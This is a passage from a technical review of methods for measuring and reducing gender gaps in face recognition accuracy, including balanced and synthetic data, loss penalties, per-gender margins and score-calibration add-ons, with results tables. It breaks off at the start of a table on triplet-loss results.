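Web photographs give a much weaker result. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, matched visible face area in celebrity images already filtered for quality, pose and brightness. The gender difference in genuine scores fell by only 24% on average. It fell by as much as 45% for Asians and rose slightly for Indians. The difference in impostor scores fell for Black people but grew for Indian and white people. When the researchers also removed men with facial hair, the difference in genuine scores became larger, and for Black people it was more than double the original.

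Hair and beards explain much of the gap in mugshots, but not in web photographs, where lighting, expression, makeup and photo editing all vary. Studies of web photographs also rely on software to label hair, gender and face area, and that software makes more mistakes on uncontrolled images.

### Whether an explained gap still counts

The title of Albiero and Bowyer's paper, *Is Face Recognition Sexist? No, Gendered Hairstyles and Biology Are*, suggests that the cause of the accuracy gap clears the technology of blame. One objection is that a system has to recognise women as they actually look. If a passport gate turns a woman away, it doesn't help her to know that it would have worked with shorter hair. In their 2021 paper, Albiero and colleagues acknowledge that some people will consider the causes irrelevant and call the technology sexist because its accuracy is unequal.

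In the matched tests, Bhatta and colleagues also kept only 684 of their 10,941 images of Caucasian women, about 6%. The result that the gap nearly disappears therefore applies only to images in which a woman's hair covers the same part of the picture as a clean-shaven man's. Part of the change also comes from removing bearded and bald men, whose variety made men easy to tell apart. This can shrink the gap without making any woman less likely to be falsely matched.

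Knowing the cause still helps in choosing a remedy. If hair hides part of the face, adding more women with the same hairstyles to the training data may not help much, because the hair would still hide that part. Asking people to uncover their faces for passport photographs could help, as could training a network specifically on partly hidden faces. Albiero and colleagues propose training networks to take account of how much skin is visible. Differences in hairstyles and makeup between cultures may also explain why women's FNMR is higher in some groups and datasets but not in others.

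Matched tests help explain why face recognition makes more errors on women. Measuring how many more errors women get in actual use requires an unmatched test, with people as they normally appear.

### Balancing facial hair and image quality

If beards affect the scores, engineers could try balancing beards in the training data. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, selected 5,000 men with at least 12 clean-shaven and 12 bearded images each from a large web collection. They trained networks on 12 images of each man, varying the number with facial hair from none to all 12, and on the same 60,000 images of 5,000 women each time.

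Training on a mix of clean-shaven and bearded images gave the most accurate networks, but accuracy still varied with facial hair. Ozturk and colleagues measured accuracy by d-prime, the separation between genuine and impostor scores. For Caucasian men, the evenly mixed training set gave 5.65 when both images showed facial hair, 5.34 when neither did, and 5.00 when only one did. Training on clean-shaven images alone gave 5.36, 5.35 and 4.76, so the mixed set helped with the hardest pairs but left the spread between the three cases about as wide. Larger training sets raised all the values and widened the spread. The tests included only men, so the effect on the gender gap is unknown, but the result suggests that balancing the training data does not cancel a difference that is visible in the photographs.

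Image quality is another possible cause, since the pictures of one group may be blurrier, darker or less frontal. Wu and Bowyer filtered VGGFace2 to build a test set of 177,000 images with similar quality, pose and brightness for eight groups. With one threshold for everybody, the final filtering changed the ratio of women's false match rate to men's from 1.9 to 1.6 for Asians, from 1.6 to 1.8 for Indians, from 2.6 to 2.4 for white people and from 5.3 to 6 for Black people. Evening out these factors therefore made little difference.

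Changing the training data had a much larger effect. The table shows the share of genuine pairs that two 100-layer ArcFace models accepted on this test, at a false match rate of one in 100,000. One model was trained on MS1MV2 and the other on Glint360K, a newer dataset.

| Group | MS1MV2, men | MS1MV2, women | Gap | Glint360K, men | Glint360K, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 93.1% | 81.6% | 11.6 | 96.8% | 90.0% | 6.8 |
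| Black | 94.1% | 91.6% | 2.6 | 97.7% | 98.0% | −0.3 |
| Indian | 95.6% | 94.6% | 1.0 | 97.2% | 98.6% | −1.3 |
| White | 97.1% | 90.1% | 7.0 | 98.8% | 95.8% | 3.0 |

Accuracy rose for both genders in all four groups, and rose more for women each time. The gains came from better training data in general, not from an effort to balance it. However, white women still had about 3.5 times as many errors as white men with either training set, so their relative disadvantage did not change. Another caution is that some of the celebrities in the test may also be in the training data.

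### Synthetic training faces

Engineers who cannot find enough photographs of a group can now generate them. Image generators can produce many pictures of a person who does not exist, which also avoids using real people's photographs without consent. *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness* (2024) describes balancing the groups by adding generated people to real data.

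*SynthFaces* (Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build a balanced face dataset entirely from synthetic images. The researchers trained a small network to generate new face embeddings for a requested gender, race and age, and a second network turned each embedding into a picture. They requested equal numbers from every group, then removed faulty images, which left about 15,000 invented people and 150,000 images. The removal upset the balance slightly, and the gender imbalance score they report afterwards corresponds to a split of roughly 54% to 46%.

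A synthetic dataset can have equal numbers of people in each group but less variety in some groups. Karpukhin and colleagues found that people generated for some rare combinations of race and age looked too much alike, because the generator had learned from real datasets with few such faces. The researchers had to remove the closest lookalikes. Generated women may also be too similar if the generator uses embeddings from an existing recogniser that places women closer together than men.

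The few gender results available for synthetic training data are not encouraging. In *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025), a network trained on real faces generally had less gender bias than networks trained on synthetic ones. Training on synthetic faces usually lowers accuracy as well. *SteerFace* (2026) describes a significant remaining gap between networks trained on synthetic faces and those trained on real ones, and attributes part of it to generators that tend to produce faces with a certain look.

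## Penalising unequal loss and training for the worse-served gender

If balanced data leaves a gap, engineers can change what training optimises. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all images, so a network can reach a low average while doing worse on women. In a 2021 experiment on celebrity faces, Cherepanova and colleagues tried two remedies. One adds a penalty when men's and women's losses differ, and the other reduces the loss of whichever gender is doing worse. Both nearly equalised men's and women's accuracy on the training images but hardly changed the gap for people not in the training data.

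### The two formulas

The penalty method minimises:

$$L+\alpha\,|L_m-L_w|$$

Here $L$ is the average loss over all images, $L_m$ and $L_w$ are the average losses over images of men and of women, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to equal loss. The program calculates all three losses on each batch of 512 images, then adjusts the network.

Min-max training minimises the larger of the two losses:

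$$\max(L_m,\,L_w)$$

At each step, this method reduces the loss only for the gender with the higher average loss. This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a society should do as well as possible by its worst-off members.

The two methods are closer than they look. If a batch has equal numbers of women and men, $L$ lies halfway between the two averages, and the penalised loss becomes:

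$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\alpha\right)L_{\text{high}}+\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\alpha\right)L_{\text{low}}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the second term disappears and only the higher loss remains, which is min-max training. Suppose men's loss is 1.0 and women's is 1.4. The average is 1.2, and the penalty adds half the difference, which is 0.2. The total is 1.4, the same as women's loss.

When $\alpha$ is larger than 0.5, the gender with the lower loss gets a negative weight, so training rewards the network for doing worse on that gender's images. The weights are 1.5 and −0.5 at $\alpha=1$, and 3.5 and −2.5 at $\alpha=3$. Women made up slightly more than half of the training data in this experiment, which shifts the weights a little.

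### Why the penalty uses loss instead of accuracy

The goal is equal accuracy, but training can't optimise accuracy directly. Training calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the result. Such a change usually leaves the same images right and the same images wrong, so accuracy stays the same and can't be used to decide how to adjust the weights. Cherepanova and colleagues used the loss instead because it changes smoothly.

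However, equal average losses do not guarantee equal accuracy. Suppose every man's image has a loss of 1, while one in 25 women's images has a loss of 25 and the rest have a loss of almost zero, so that both averages are about 1. In CosFace with the usual settings, the margin lowers the correct person's score by 22.4, so an image with a loss of 1 is still closest to its own centre, while an image with a loss of 25 is closer to another person's. Accuracy is therefore 100% for men and 96% for women.

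Other fairness goals are designed for yes-or-no decisions. Equalised odds, for example, requires both the rate of correct alarms and the rate of false alarms to be the same across genders. A model that detects disease in X-rays meets this goal if it flags the same share of ill women as ill men, and the same share of healthy women as healthy men. Cherepanova and colleagues used penalties based on such goals for chest X-rays but not for faces.

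A network that learns to name 9,177 people has no single "yes" answer to equalise between women and men. Each person also belongs to only one gender group, so the images of a particular man include no women to compare him with. Demographic parity fits even worse, because it requires each answer to be equally common for women and men, while a perfect recogniser would give men's names only to men. *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier* (Gong, Liu and Jain, 2020) rejects demographic parity for the similar reason that a person's identity and demographic group are tied together.

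Verification ends in a yes-or-no decision, and equalised odds means that both genders have the same false match rate and the same false non-match rate at one threshold. Classification training doesn't involve that decision, so a penalty for violating equalised odds has to use similarity scores.

### Results on training, validation and test images

The table shows accuracy for ResNet-18, with the men's figure first in each pair and gaps in percentage points. Only the test images show people who were not in the training data.

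| Method | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.7% / 94.7% | 84.4% / 77.1% | 93.2% / 88.6% | 3.0 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| Penalty, α = 0.5 | 79.7% / 80.2% | 80.6% / 75.0% | 93.4% / 89.1% | −0.5 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 32.8% / 34.1% | 69.4% / 63.8% | 90.9% / 86.9% | −1.3 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Penalty, α = 3 | 0% / 0% | 0.8% / 0.7% | 7.1% / 5.9% | 0 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
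| Min-max | 78.0% / 78.0% | 80.5% / 74.6% | 93.3% / 89.1% | 0.0 | 5.9 | 4.2 |

With a mild penalty ($\alpha=0.5$), the training gap disappeared, but training accuracy fell sharply. Accuracy on test images of new people rose slightly, by 0.2 points for men and 0.5 for women, but the 0.3-point change in the gap could easily be chance.

The validation gap shrank more, from 7.3 to 5.6 points, but only because accuracy fell further for men (3.8 points) than for women (2.1 points).

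Levelling down also explains the smaller test gap at $\alpha=1$. The gap fell to 4.0 points because men lost 2.3 points of accuracy and women lost 1.7. At $\alpha=3$, training collapsed, probably because of the large negative weight. A network that has learned nothing gives nearly everyone the same high loss, so it incurs almost no penalty. The gap of 1.2 points at this setting is not meaningful, because the network fails to recognise more than 90% of the images.

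Min-max training gave nearly the same results as the penalty with $\alpha=0.5$, as the algebra predicts. The two rows are therefore best read as two runs of almost the same method, not as separate evidence from two methods. Their agreement makes it less likely that an unlucky run hid a large benefit.

The pattern was the same in the deeper ResNet-152. With $\alpha=0.5$, its training gap went from 1.1 to −1.3 points and its test gap from 4.2 to 3.9. With $\alpha=1$, the test gap was 3.4 points, but accuracy fell by 1.6 points for men and 0.8 for women. Every penalised network had a slightly smaller test gap than its baseline, so a small real effect is possible. In the two cases where accuracy did not fall, and in min-max training, the gap narrowed by 0.3 or 0.4 points.

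### Calculating the penalty on held-out images

A penalty loses its effect once the network fits the training images, so one possible fix is to calculate it on images that the network does not use to learn identities. Cherepanova and colleagues set aside 10% of the training images for this, about two per person. The baseline below is a ResNet-18 trained on the other 90% without a penalty.

| Method | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
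|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.1% / 93.8% | 81.8% / 73.5% | 92.7% / 87.9% | 3.3 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Penalty, α = 0.5 | 75.1% / 62.1% | 76.7% / 69.4% | 92.4% / 88.1% | 13.0 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 31.3% / 21.5% | 60.0% / 50.3% | 87.1% / 81.1% | 9.8 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Penalty, α = 3 | 0% / 0% | 2.2% / 1.6% | 16.0% / 12.8% | 0 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

Cherepanova and colleagues' figures for faces do not support their claim that fairness on the test set deteriorated whenever they used held-out images. With $\alpha=0.5$, the test gap narrowed from 4.8 to 4.3 points, and women's accuracy rose by 0.2. With $\alpha=1$, the gap widened to 6.0 points. Both changes in the gap are small enough to be chance. The gap also narrowed at $\alpha=3$, but only because the network had collapsed again.

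Here too, whether the disparity grew depends on how it is measured. With $\alpha=1$, women's error rate rose from 12.1% to 18.9% and men's from 7.3% to 12.9%. The gap widened, but the ratio of women's error rate to men's fell from 1.66 to 1.47. The lower ratio is no reason to prefer this network, since it makes many more errors on both genders.

The held-out penalty therefore brought no reliable benefit at $\alpha=0.5$ and clearly lowered accuracy at $\alpha=1$. The claim that it always made fairness worse is too strong. The network may have overfitted to the held-out images, as Cherepanova and colleagues suggest, but they do not report the gap on the held-out 10%, so readers cannot check whether the network achieved equality there. They also do not explain why the training gap grew to 13.0 points.

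### Overfitting

Overfitting could defeat a penalty by removing the training gap it acts on, or by letting the network satisfy it only on the training images. Veldanda and colleagues show the first problem in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*. They trained networks of different sizes to tell whether a celebrity in CelebA was blond. Only 6% of the blond people were men, and the networks missed blond men far more often than blond women. MinDiff, a penalty on differences between the two groups' outputs, reduced this gap from 48.8 to 37.1 percentage points in a small network, but only from 42.5 to 41.6 in the largest. A network big enough to memorise the data reached zero training loss after about 20,000 steps, which left no gap on the training images for MinDiff to penalise.

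The researchers then tried to stop the network from memorising the data, using either early stopping or flooding, which raises the training loss whenever it falls below a chosen floor. They compared overall error after setting a separate threshold for each gender, so that the shares of blond men and blond women missed differed by at most 10 percentage points. For the largest network, the error was 6.1% with MinDiff alone and 4.7% when either method was added. With early stopping, a stronger MinDiff penalty gave a lower error, so the improvement probably did not come from early stopping alone.

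In the face recognition experiment, the penalty did not switch off, since ResNet-18 still got about a fifth of its training images wrong at $\alpha=0.5$. The penalty was small because the losses were equal. Flooding may not help, since it only keeps the loss from getting too low.

In *FRAPPE* (2023), a model trained on a standard table of personal records instead of images satisfied a penalty only on its training data. When the penalty could use group labels for only 0.1% of the training data, the gap on that data soon vanished while the test gap kept growing. With plenty of labels, both gaps were low. This suggests that a penalty needs many labelled examples, which may be a weakness of the held-out method for faces. However, the ordinary penalty failed on new people even though it used gender labels for the whole training set.

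Cherepanova and colleagues measured the AUC of chest X-ray models, which is the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. The average gender difference in AUC on the test set was 0.047 without a penalty, 0.087 with an equalised odds penalty and 0.028 with an equal-loss penalty. The test set had only 234 images, so chance could explain much of this variation.

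### The discarded head

The head may have learned to treat women and men equally while the embeddings stayed the same. The results at $\alpha=1$ give this some support. The head classified only about a third of its training images correctly, yet nearest-neighbour matching of embeddings found the right person for about two thirds of the validation images, which show many of the same people but were not used in training. The embeddings still held information about identity that the head no longer used well. This comparison is rough, because a head's measured accuracy depends on whether the program subtracts the margin before counting correct answers.

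Discarding the head can't be the main cause, because the penalised networks were no fairer on the validation images even with the head in place. Those images were new photographs of the same people, so a head that had learned a general way to treat women and men equally should have worked on them. The penalty may still have changed the head more than the embeddings.

### Loss as a poor substitute

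Min-max training made the losses for the two genders similar on the training images, and accuracy on those images was 78.0% for both, so loss was a good substitute for accuracy there. However, the equal accuracy did not carry over to new people.

One possible reason is that the test no longer uses the head's centres. Another is that the penalty equalises average loss, whereas errors depend on extreme scores. Men and women can have the same average loss even if women have more images that closely resemble someone else's. Linghu and colleagues similarly argue that balanced training data can improve average scores without fixing the extreme ones that cause false matches at strict thresholds.

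Changes in hair and makeup may also limit how much these methods help, because giving women's images more weight in training does not make two pictures of the same woman more alike. This would explain why women's test accuracy rose by only half a point under both min-max training and the mild penalty.

### Later methods that act on embeddings and scores

Later studies have not settled whether an equal-loss penalty can work for women outside the training data, because they use a different penalty, a different task or different groups. In their 2025 review, Kotwal and Marcel list five training-time methods for face recognition that were tested on RFW, the set of image pairs from four ethnic groups. These studies can still show whether some other penalty works on new data.

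Gong and colleagues had already tried a penalty on the embeddings. It measures how widely each person's images spread around their average embedding, and increases as that spread moves further from the average for all groups. Their full method reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across four ethnic groups from 1.11 to 0.60 points on RFW. The method also adjusted the network separately for each group, so this result does not show how much the penalty contributed.

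Kotwal and Marcel (2024), in *Mitigating Demographic Bias in Face Recognition via Regularized Score Calibration*, penalise differences in similarity scores between ethnic groups. For each group, they fit a curve that converts a score into the probability that two images show the same person. One part of their penalty grows when a group's genuine and impostor scores fit its curve badly, and another grows when the groups' curves differ. They alternate between fitting the curves and adjusting a pretrained face recognition network.

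The researchers adjusted a 100-layer network using 86,310 images from VGGFace2 and tested it on RFW. Average accuracy rose from 96.7% to 97.8%, and the standard deviation across groups fell from 0.96 to 0.60 points. Accuracy improved in all four groups. But the baseline had no extra training on VGGFace2, so some of the gain may come from that training instead of the penalty. When they used MORPH mugshots instead, about three quarters of which show Black people, average accuracy fell below the baseline to 95.7%, and the standard deviation rose slightly to 0.99 points.

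Conti and Clémençon (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in Facial Recognition Systems*, examined whether scores against centres can substitute for scores between images. On their training data, the ethnic groups ranked in the same order of accuracy under both kinds of score. They then left the backbone unchanged and trained a small add-on that converts each embedding into a new one.

The add-on learns to match every group's scores to those for white faces. Suppose 5% of genuine scores for Indian faces are below 0.50 and 5% of those for white faces are below 0.55. The add-on then learns to move a genuine score of 0.50 for an Indian face to 0.55. It does the same for impostor scores. The loss does more than equalise averages, because it gives extra weight to the rare scores that determine low error rates.

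The table shows results on RFW with a single threshold for everybody. Each of the two ratios is the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, so 1 means the rates are equal.

| Overall false match rate | False match ratio, before | After | False non-match ratio, before | After | Overall false non-match rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.68 | 2.04 | 1.41 | 1.24 | 6.19% | 6.10% |
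| 1 in 100,000 | 3.13 | 2.29 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 13.39% | 13.44% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.75 | 2.37 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 23.15% | 23.30% |

Both kinds of inequality fell with almost no change in overall accuracy, though results for white people got worse on the training data. This is some evidence that a fairness goal based on centres can carry over to another dataset. One possible reason is that the add-on has only about a million weights besides the centres, so it can memorise less of its training data than a full backbone can. It also targets the whole range of scores.

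An earlier method from the same research group does address gender. Conti, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Face Recognition Using the von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model*, also train a small add-on to a finished network. Their loss has separate settings for how tightly women's and men's images cluster around each person's centre. They report that choosing these settings carefully significantly reduced gender bias on several datasets. This is more encouraging than the equal-loss results but does not contradict them, because the method neither penalises a difference in average loss nor retrains the backbone.

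## Larger margins for women and losses on pairs of faces

Engineers can also train a model with different margins for women and men, although CosFace and ArcFace normally use the same margin for everyone. In an experiment with celebrity photographs, a larger margin for women helped the model separate the women in the training data, but made it worse at recognising women it had not been trained on. Other methods adjust the margin for each image, change the scores directly, or compare pairs of faces during training.

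### How a larger margin separates faces

Women tend to have lower genuine scores and higher impostor scores than men. In Conti and colleagues' geometric description, each woman's images spread more widely around her centre, the centres of different women lie closer together, or both. A larger margin should help with both problems.

Suppose a photograph of a woman has a cosine of 0.7 with her own centre and 0.2 with the only other centre. The table shows the CosFace loss calculation for this photograph with a scale of 64.

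| Margin | Own score after the margin | Rival's score | Loss | Angle at which the scores are level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 22.4 | 12.8 | 0.00007 | 57° |
| 0.75 | −3.2 | 12.8 | 16.0 | 18° |

With the smaller margin, this photograph has almost no effect on training. With the larger margin, its loss is 16. Training can reduce that loss by pulling the photograph towards the woman's own centre, which tightens her cluster, or by pushing the rival centre away, which leaves more space between people.

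The last column shows how close the photograph must be to its own centre to match the rival, if the rival doesn't move. Moving the photograph is not always enough. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so with a margin of 0.75, even a photograph exactly at its own centre matches its rivals only if each has a cosine of 0.25 or less, an angle of at least 76 degrees. With a margin of 0.35, an angle of 49 degrees is enough.

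*Mitigating Bias in Face Recognition Using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Deng, 2020) describes a method that uses different margins for different ethnic groups. Wang and Deng set the margin for white faces by hand and chose the others by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and reward. *Consistent Instance False Positive Improves Fairness in Face Recognition* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists results for this method after training on 2 million images of 38,000 people. Compared with ordinary CosFace, the learned margins raised average accuracy on RFW from 94.3% to 95.0% and reduced the standard deviation across ethnic groups from 1.90 to 0.77 points. Accuracy rose from 92.2% to 94.3% for African faces and fell from 96.6% to 96.0% for white faces. The method was designed for race, so these results do not show whether it would work for gender.

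### The test with a larger margin for women

Cherepanova and colleagues applied the idea to gender in their 2021 experiment with CelebA, keeping the margin at 0.35 for men and raising it to 0.75 for women. Each pair in the table lists accuracy with the ordinary margin first, then with the larger margin for women.

| Network | Images | Men | Women | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Training | 97.7% → 94.5% | 94.7% → 91.8% | 3.0 → 2.7 |
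| ResNet-18 | Validation | 84.4% → 83.2% | 77.1% → 79.3% | 7.3 → 3.9 |
| ResNet-18 | Test | 93.2% → 92.9% | 88.6% → 87.3% | 4.6 → 5.6 |
| ResNet-152 | Training | 99.3% → 99.3% | 98.2% → 98.9% | 1.1 → 0.4 |
| ResNet-152 | Validation | 89.0% → 87.5% | 82.7% → 86.1% | 6.3 → 1.4 |
| ResNet-152 | Test | 94.9% → 93.8% | 90.7% → 85.7% | 4.2 → 8.1 |

The larger margin for women worked as intended on new photographs of people in the training data. ResNet-152's accuracy rose 3.4 points for women and fell 1.5 points for men, which closed most of the gap.

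On new people, accuracy fell for both genders, but more for women. ResNet-152's error rate rose from 9.3% to 14.3% for women and from 5.1% to 6.2% for men, widening the gap by 3.9 points. ResNet-18's gap widened by only 1 point, which could be chance.

The two networks differ more on the training images. Cherepanova and colleagues write that the larger margin improved women's accuracy on these images. This is true of ResNet-152, but women's accuracy fell by 2.9 points with ResNet-18, which may be too small to meet such a strict margin.

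Cherepanova and colleagues also measured the angles that the margin was supposed to change. The within-person angle is the average angle between a person's images and the average of that person's embeddings. The between-person angle is the angle from that average to the nearest other person's. A good network has small within-person angles and large between-person angles. These are the results for ResNet-152:

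| Images | Angle | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Within-person | 33.2° → 33.8° | 35.6° → 27.5° |
| Validation | Between-person | 68.3° → 68.2° | 68.3° → 71.2° |
| Test | Within-person | 43.2° → 44.4° | 48.3° → 50.0° |
| Test | Between-person | 70.1° → 69.0° | 69.1° → 67.0° |

The clusters became much tighter and moved further apart for women in the training data, but became slightly looser and moved closer together for women not in it. The validation and test sets differ too much to compare their angles directly, but the direction of the changes is clear.

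Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that the network overfitted. One plausible explanation, which the experiment does not test, is that it met the stricter margin by learning details specific to each training woman, such as her hairstyle or the style of her publicity photographs, at the expense of features that help tell women apart in general.

It also doesn't show that every larger margin would fail. Cherepanova and colleagues report only one value, 0.75, and in the original CosFace experiments, training failed to converge above 0.45. A small increase, or margins that a program adjusts during training, might avoid the damage. Wang and Deng's results for race came from a training set that is harder to memorise because it has about four times as many people.

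### A margin for each image

Xu and colleagues increase the margin for any image that resembles too many strangers, whatever the person's gender or race. In each batch, their program finds the cosine that only one in 10,000 comparisons between an image and a wrong centre exceeds. It then counts how many wrong centres exceed that threshold for each image, and divides the count by the average to get a ratio $r$. The loss adds a multiple of this ratio to every rival's cosine:

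$$\ell = \log\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq p} \exp\big(s\,[\cos\theta_k+\alpha r-(\cos\theta_p-m)]\big)\Big)$$

Adding $\alpha r$ to every rival has the same effect on the loss as raising the margin from $m$ to $m+\alpha r$. In a training set of 28,000 people, an average image would exceed the threshold with 2.8 wrong centres, so an image that exceeds it with 14 has a ratio $r$ of 5. With an illustrative $\alpha$ of 0.02 and a normal margin $m$ of 0.35, that image's margin would be 0.45 and an average image's would be 0.37. The final version also gives close lookalikes more weight by multiplying each one by the square of its cosine.

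The method needs no gender labels. Because women tend to have higher impostor scores, their images should get larger margins on average, but so should images of any man who resembles many others. The method also uses the larger margin only where there are too many false matches, while the CelebA experiment used it for every image of a woman.

Xu and colleagues trained networks on BUPT-Balancedface, which has 1.3 million images of 28,000 celebrities and roughly equal numbers of people from four ethnic groups. Compared with ArcFace, their loss function raised a 50-layer network's average accuracy on RFW from 95.7% to 96.5% and reduced the standard deviation across ethnic groups from 0.73 to 0.57 points. In a 100-layer network, the average rose from 96.2% to 96.8% and the standard deviation fell from 0.98 to 0.82. Accuracy improved for all four groups in both networks.

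The improvement in equality depends on the settings. In a 34-layer network, the standard deviation ranged from 0.69 to 1.05 points as the researchers changed the weight given to close lookalikes. They appear to have chosen the settings by comparing results on RFW, which they also used for the final test, so the reported figures may be somewhat optimistic.

The evidence on gender comes from BFW, whose eight groups combine gender and ethnicity. Xu and colleagues report that their network accepted more genuine pairs than Wang and Deng's at the same false match rate, for both women and men. They also measured how much the groups' false match rates differed relative to the overall rate. At an overall rate of one in 10,000, this measure was 1.67 for their network and 2.91 for Wang and Deng's. These results are encouraging, but they do not show how much the penalty narrows the gender gap, because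 the paper does not give separate error rates for women and men, and on BFW it compares the method only with Wang and Deng's, not with ordinary training.

### A separate spread for women and men

Conti and colleagues designed their add-on, which they call the Ethical Module, specifically for gender. Their loss treats a person's embeddings as a cloud of points around a centre on a sphere. The von Mises-Fisher distribution, the sphere's counterpart to the bell curve, describes that cloud:

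$$f(z)=C(\kappa)\,e^{\kappa\cos\theta}$$

Here $f(z)$ is the density at embedding $z$, and $\theta$ is the angle between the embedding and the centre. A higher concentration $\kappa$ raises the density near the centre and lowers it further away, and $C(\kappa)$ keeps the total probability at 1.

The loss uses one concentration for men and another for women:

$$\ell=-\log\frac{C(\kappa_p)\,e^{\kappa_p\cos\theta_p}}{\sum_k C(\kappa_k)\,e^{\kappa_k\cos\theta_k}}$$

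Here $p$ is the person in the image, the sum covers everybody in the training data, and each person's $\kappa$ depends only on gender. If both genders had the same $\kappa$, the formula would reduce to the softmax loss on cosines, with $\kappa$ as the scale and no margin. With two values, training pulls images towards their own centres and pushes other people's centres away with different strengths for women and men. These effects compete, so Conti and colleagues could not predict the best values and searched for them by trial and error.

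They trained the module on MS1MV3, which has 5.1 million images of 93,000 people, using gender labels from a classifier. They dropped 835 people whose images the classifier labeled inconsistently. The system needs no gender labels after training. Each training run took eight hours on one graphics processor.

The researchers chose three pairs of settings based on tests on IJB-C, then tested the resulting modules on Labeled Faces in the Wild. The table shows results for a 50-layer ArcFace network. Each ratio is the higher of the two genders' error rates divided by the lower. The threshold is set so that the gender with more false matches has a false match rate of one in 10,000.

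| Version | κ for men | κ for women | Overall FNMR | FNMR ratio | FMR ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | – | – | 0.078% | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| Aimed at equal false matches | 15 | 20 | 0.151% | 11.2 | 2.1 |
| Aimed at equal false non-matches | 25 | 20 | 0.100% | 5.9 | 33.7 |
| Aimed at both | 45 | 30 | 0.164% | 9.2 | 2.4 |

The module can change the gender gap substantially, but reducing one kind of inequality often increases the other. The settings meant to equalize false non-matches nearly halved the false non-match ratio but multiplied the false match ratio by seven. The settings meant to equalize both kinds of error reduced both ratios but doubled the overall FNMR. That increase was less than a tenth of a percentage point because this test is so easy.

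Conti and colleagues also tried the module on three smaller networks. With a small CosFace network, the settings aimed at equal false matches reduced the false match ratio from 2.5 to 1.1 but raised the overall FNMR from 1.7% to 3.7%. Across all four networks and two thresholds, the settings aimed at both kinds of equality achieved both in only two of eight cases.

The ratios do not show how each gender's false match rate changed. The threshold keeps the worse gender's rate at one in 10,000, so a lower ratio means the other gender's rate has risen. If women had more false matches throughout, the settings aimed at equal false matches raised men's rate from about 0.2 to 0.5 in 10,000 and left women's unchanged. If the threshold had kept the overall rate fixed instead, women's rate would have fallen and men's would have risen.

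The FNMR ratios are also uncertain. The test had 232,000 genuine pairs of men but only 9,800 of women, and the original network rejected fewer than 200 pairs in total, so women's rate probably depends on a few dozen pairs. Many of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild are also in MS1MV2, a dataset closely related to the module's training set, so the results may not hold for new people. They are still some of the most direct evidence that training can change the gender gap without retraining the backbone, although engineers have to choose which error to equalise.

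### Matching one group's scores to another's

The centroid fairness loss, which Conti and Clémençon use to train their add-on, avoids this search for settings by giving every score an explicit target, taken from a reference group. For a genuine score $s$ between an image and a centre in group $a$, the loss is:

$$\ell=\frac{1}{F_a(s)}\Big[s_{\text{new}}-F_r^{-1}\big(F_a(s)\big)\Big]^2$$

Here $F_a(s)$ is the share of genuine scores in group $a$ that are no higher than $s$, and $s_{\text{new}}$ is the score after the add-on. The term $F_r^{-1}(F_a(s))$ is the score at the same position in the reference group $r$. Impostor scores have a matching formula that counts down from the highest score. The full loss also divides by the number of pairs in each group, so that large groups don't dominate.

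Because of the fraction in front, a genuine score with only 0.1% of the group's scores below it counts 100 times as much as one with 10% below it. Without this weighting, 90% of the terms for genuine pairs would correspond to thresholds that reject more than a tenth of those pairs, and few real systems would use such thresholds.

Conti and Clémençon trained the add-on in 40 minutes on BUPT-Globalface, which has 2 million images of 38,000 people. The dataset has labels for race but not gender, and they tested the method only on race and skin tone.

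They also compared people with light and dark skin. At an overall false match rate of one in 10,000, their measure of inequality fell from 3.15 to 1.51. For two groups, this means the higher false match rate fell from about ten times the lower one to a little over twice. Accuracy fell more than on RFW, with the overall FNMR rising from 26.7% to 28.7%. At a more lenient false match rate of one in 100, the FNMR hardly changed.

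Engineers could apply the method to gender by labeling the training images by gender and making men the reference group. The goal of the add-on would then be to raise women's genuine scores and lower their impostor scores. The results for women might differ from those for the ethnic groups, especially if hair and makeup cause much of the gap.

### Training on triplets

All the methods so far train by comparing images with centres. The triplet loss instead compares images with each other, as a system in use does. Serna, Morales and colleagues (2020), in *SensitiveLoss*, use it to train a single extra layer on top of a finished network. For each triplet, training reduces:

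$$\|\varphi(A)-\varphi(P)\|^2-\|\varphi(A)-\varphi(N)\|^2+\Delta$$

Here $A$ and $P$ are embeddings of the same person, $N$ is the embedding of someone else, $\varphi$ is the extra layer, and $\Delta$ is a margin. (The paper prints the two distances the other way round, which would push a person's own images apart and is presumably a slip.)

Each batch has three images of each of 300 people, with equal numbers from every demographic group. The program keeps only the triplets in which the stranger is further away than the second image of the same person, but by less than the margin. A group whose members the network separates badly usually has more of these triplets, so it has more influence on training. In a restricted version, all three images must come from the same group, such as Asian women.

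Serna and colleagues tested three networks on DiveFace, which has 24,000 people in six equal groups defined by gender and ethnicity. They trained the layer on 80% of the people, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until everyone had been in a test set. The table shows the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. The figures are for the unrestricted version, averaged over the three ethnic groups.

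| Network | Men before | Men after | Women before | Women after | Gap before | Gap after |
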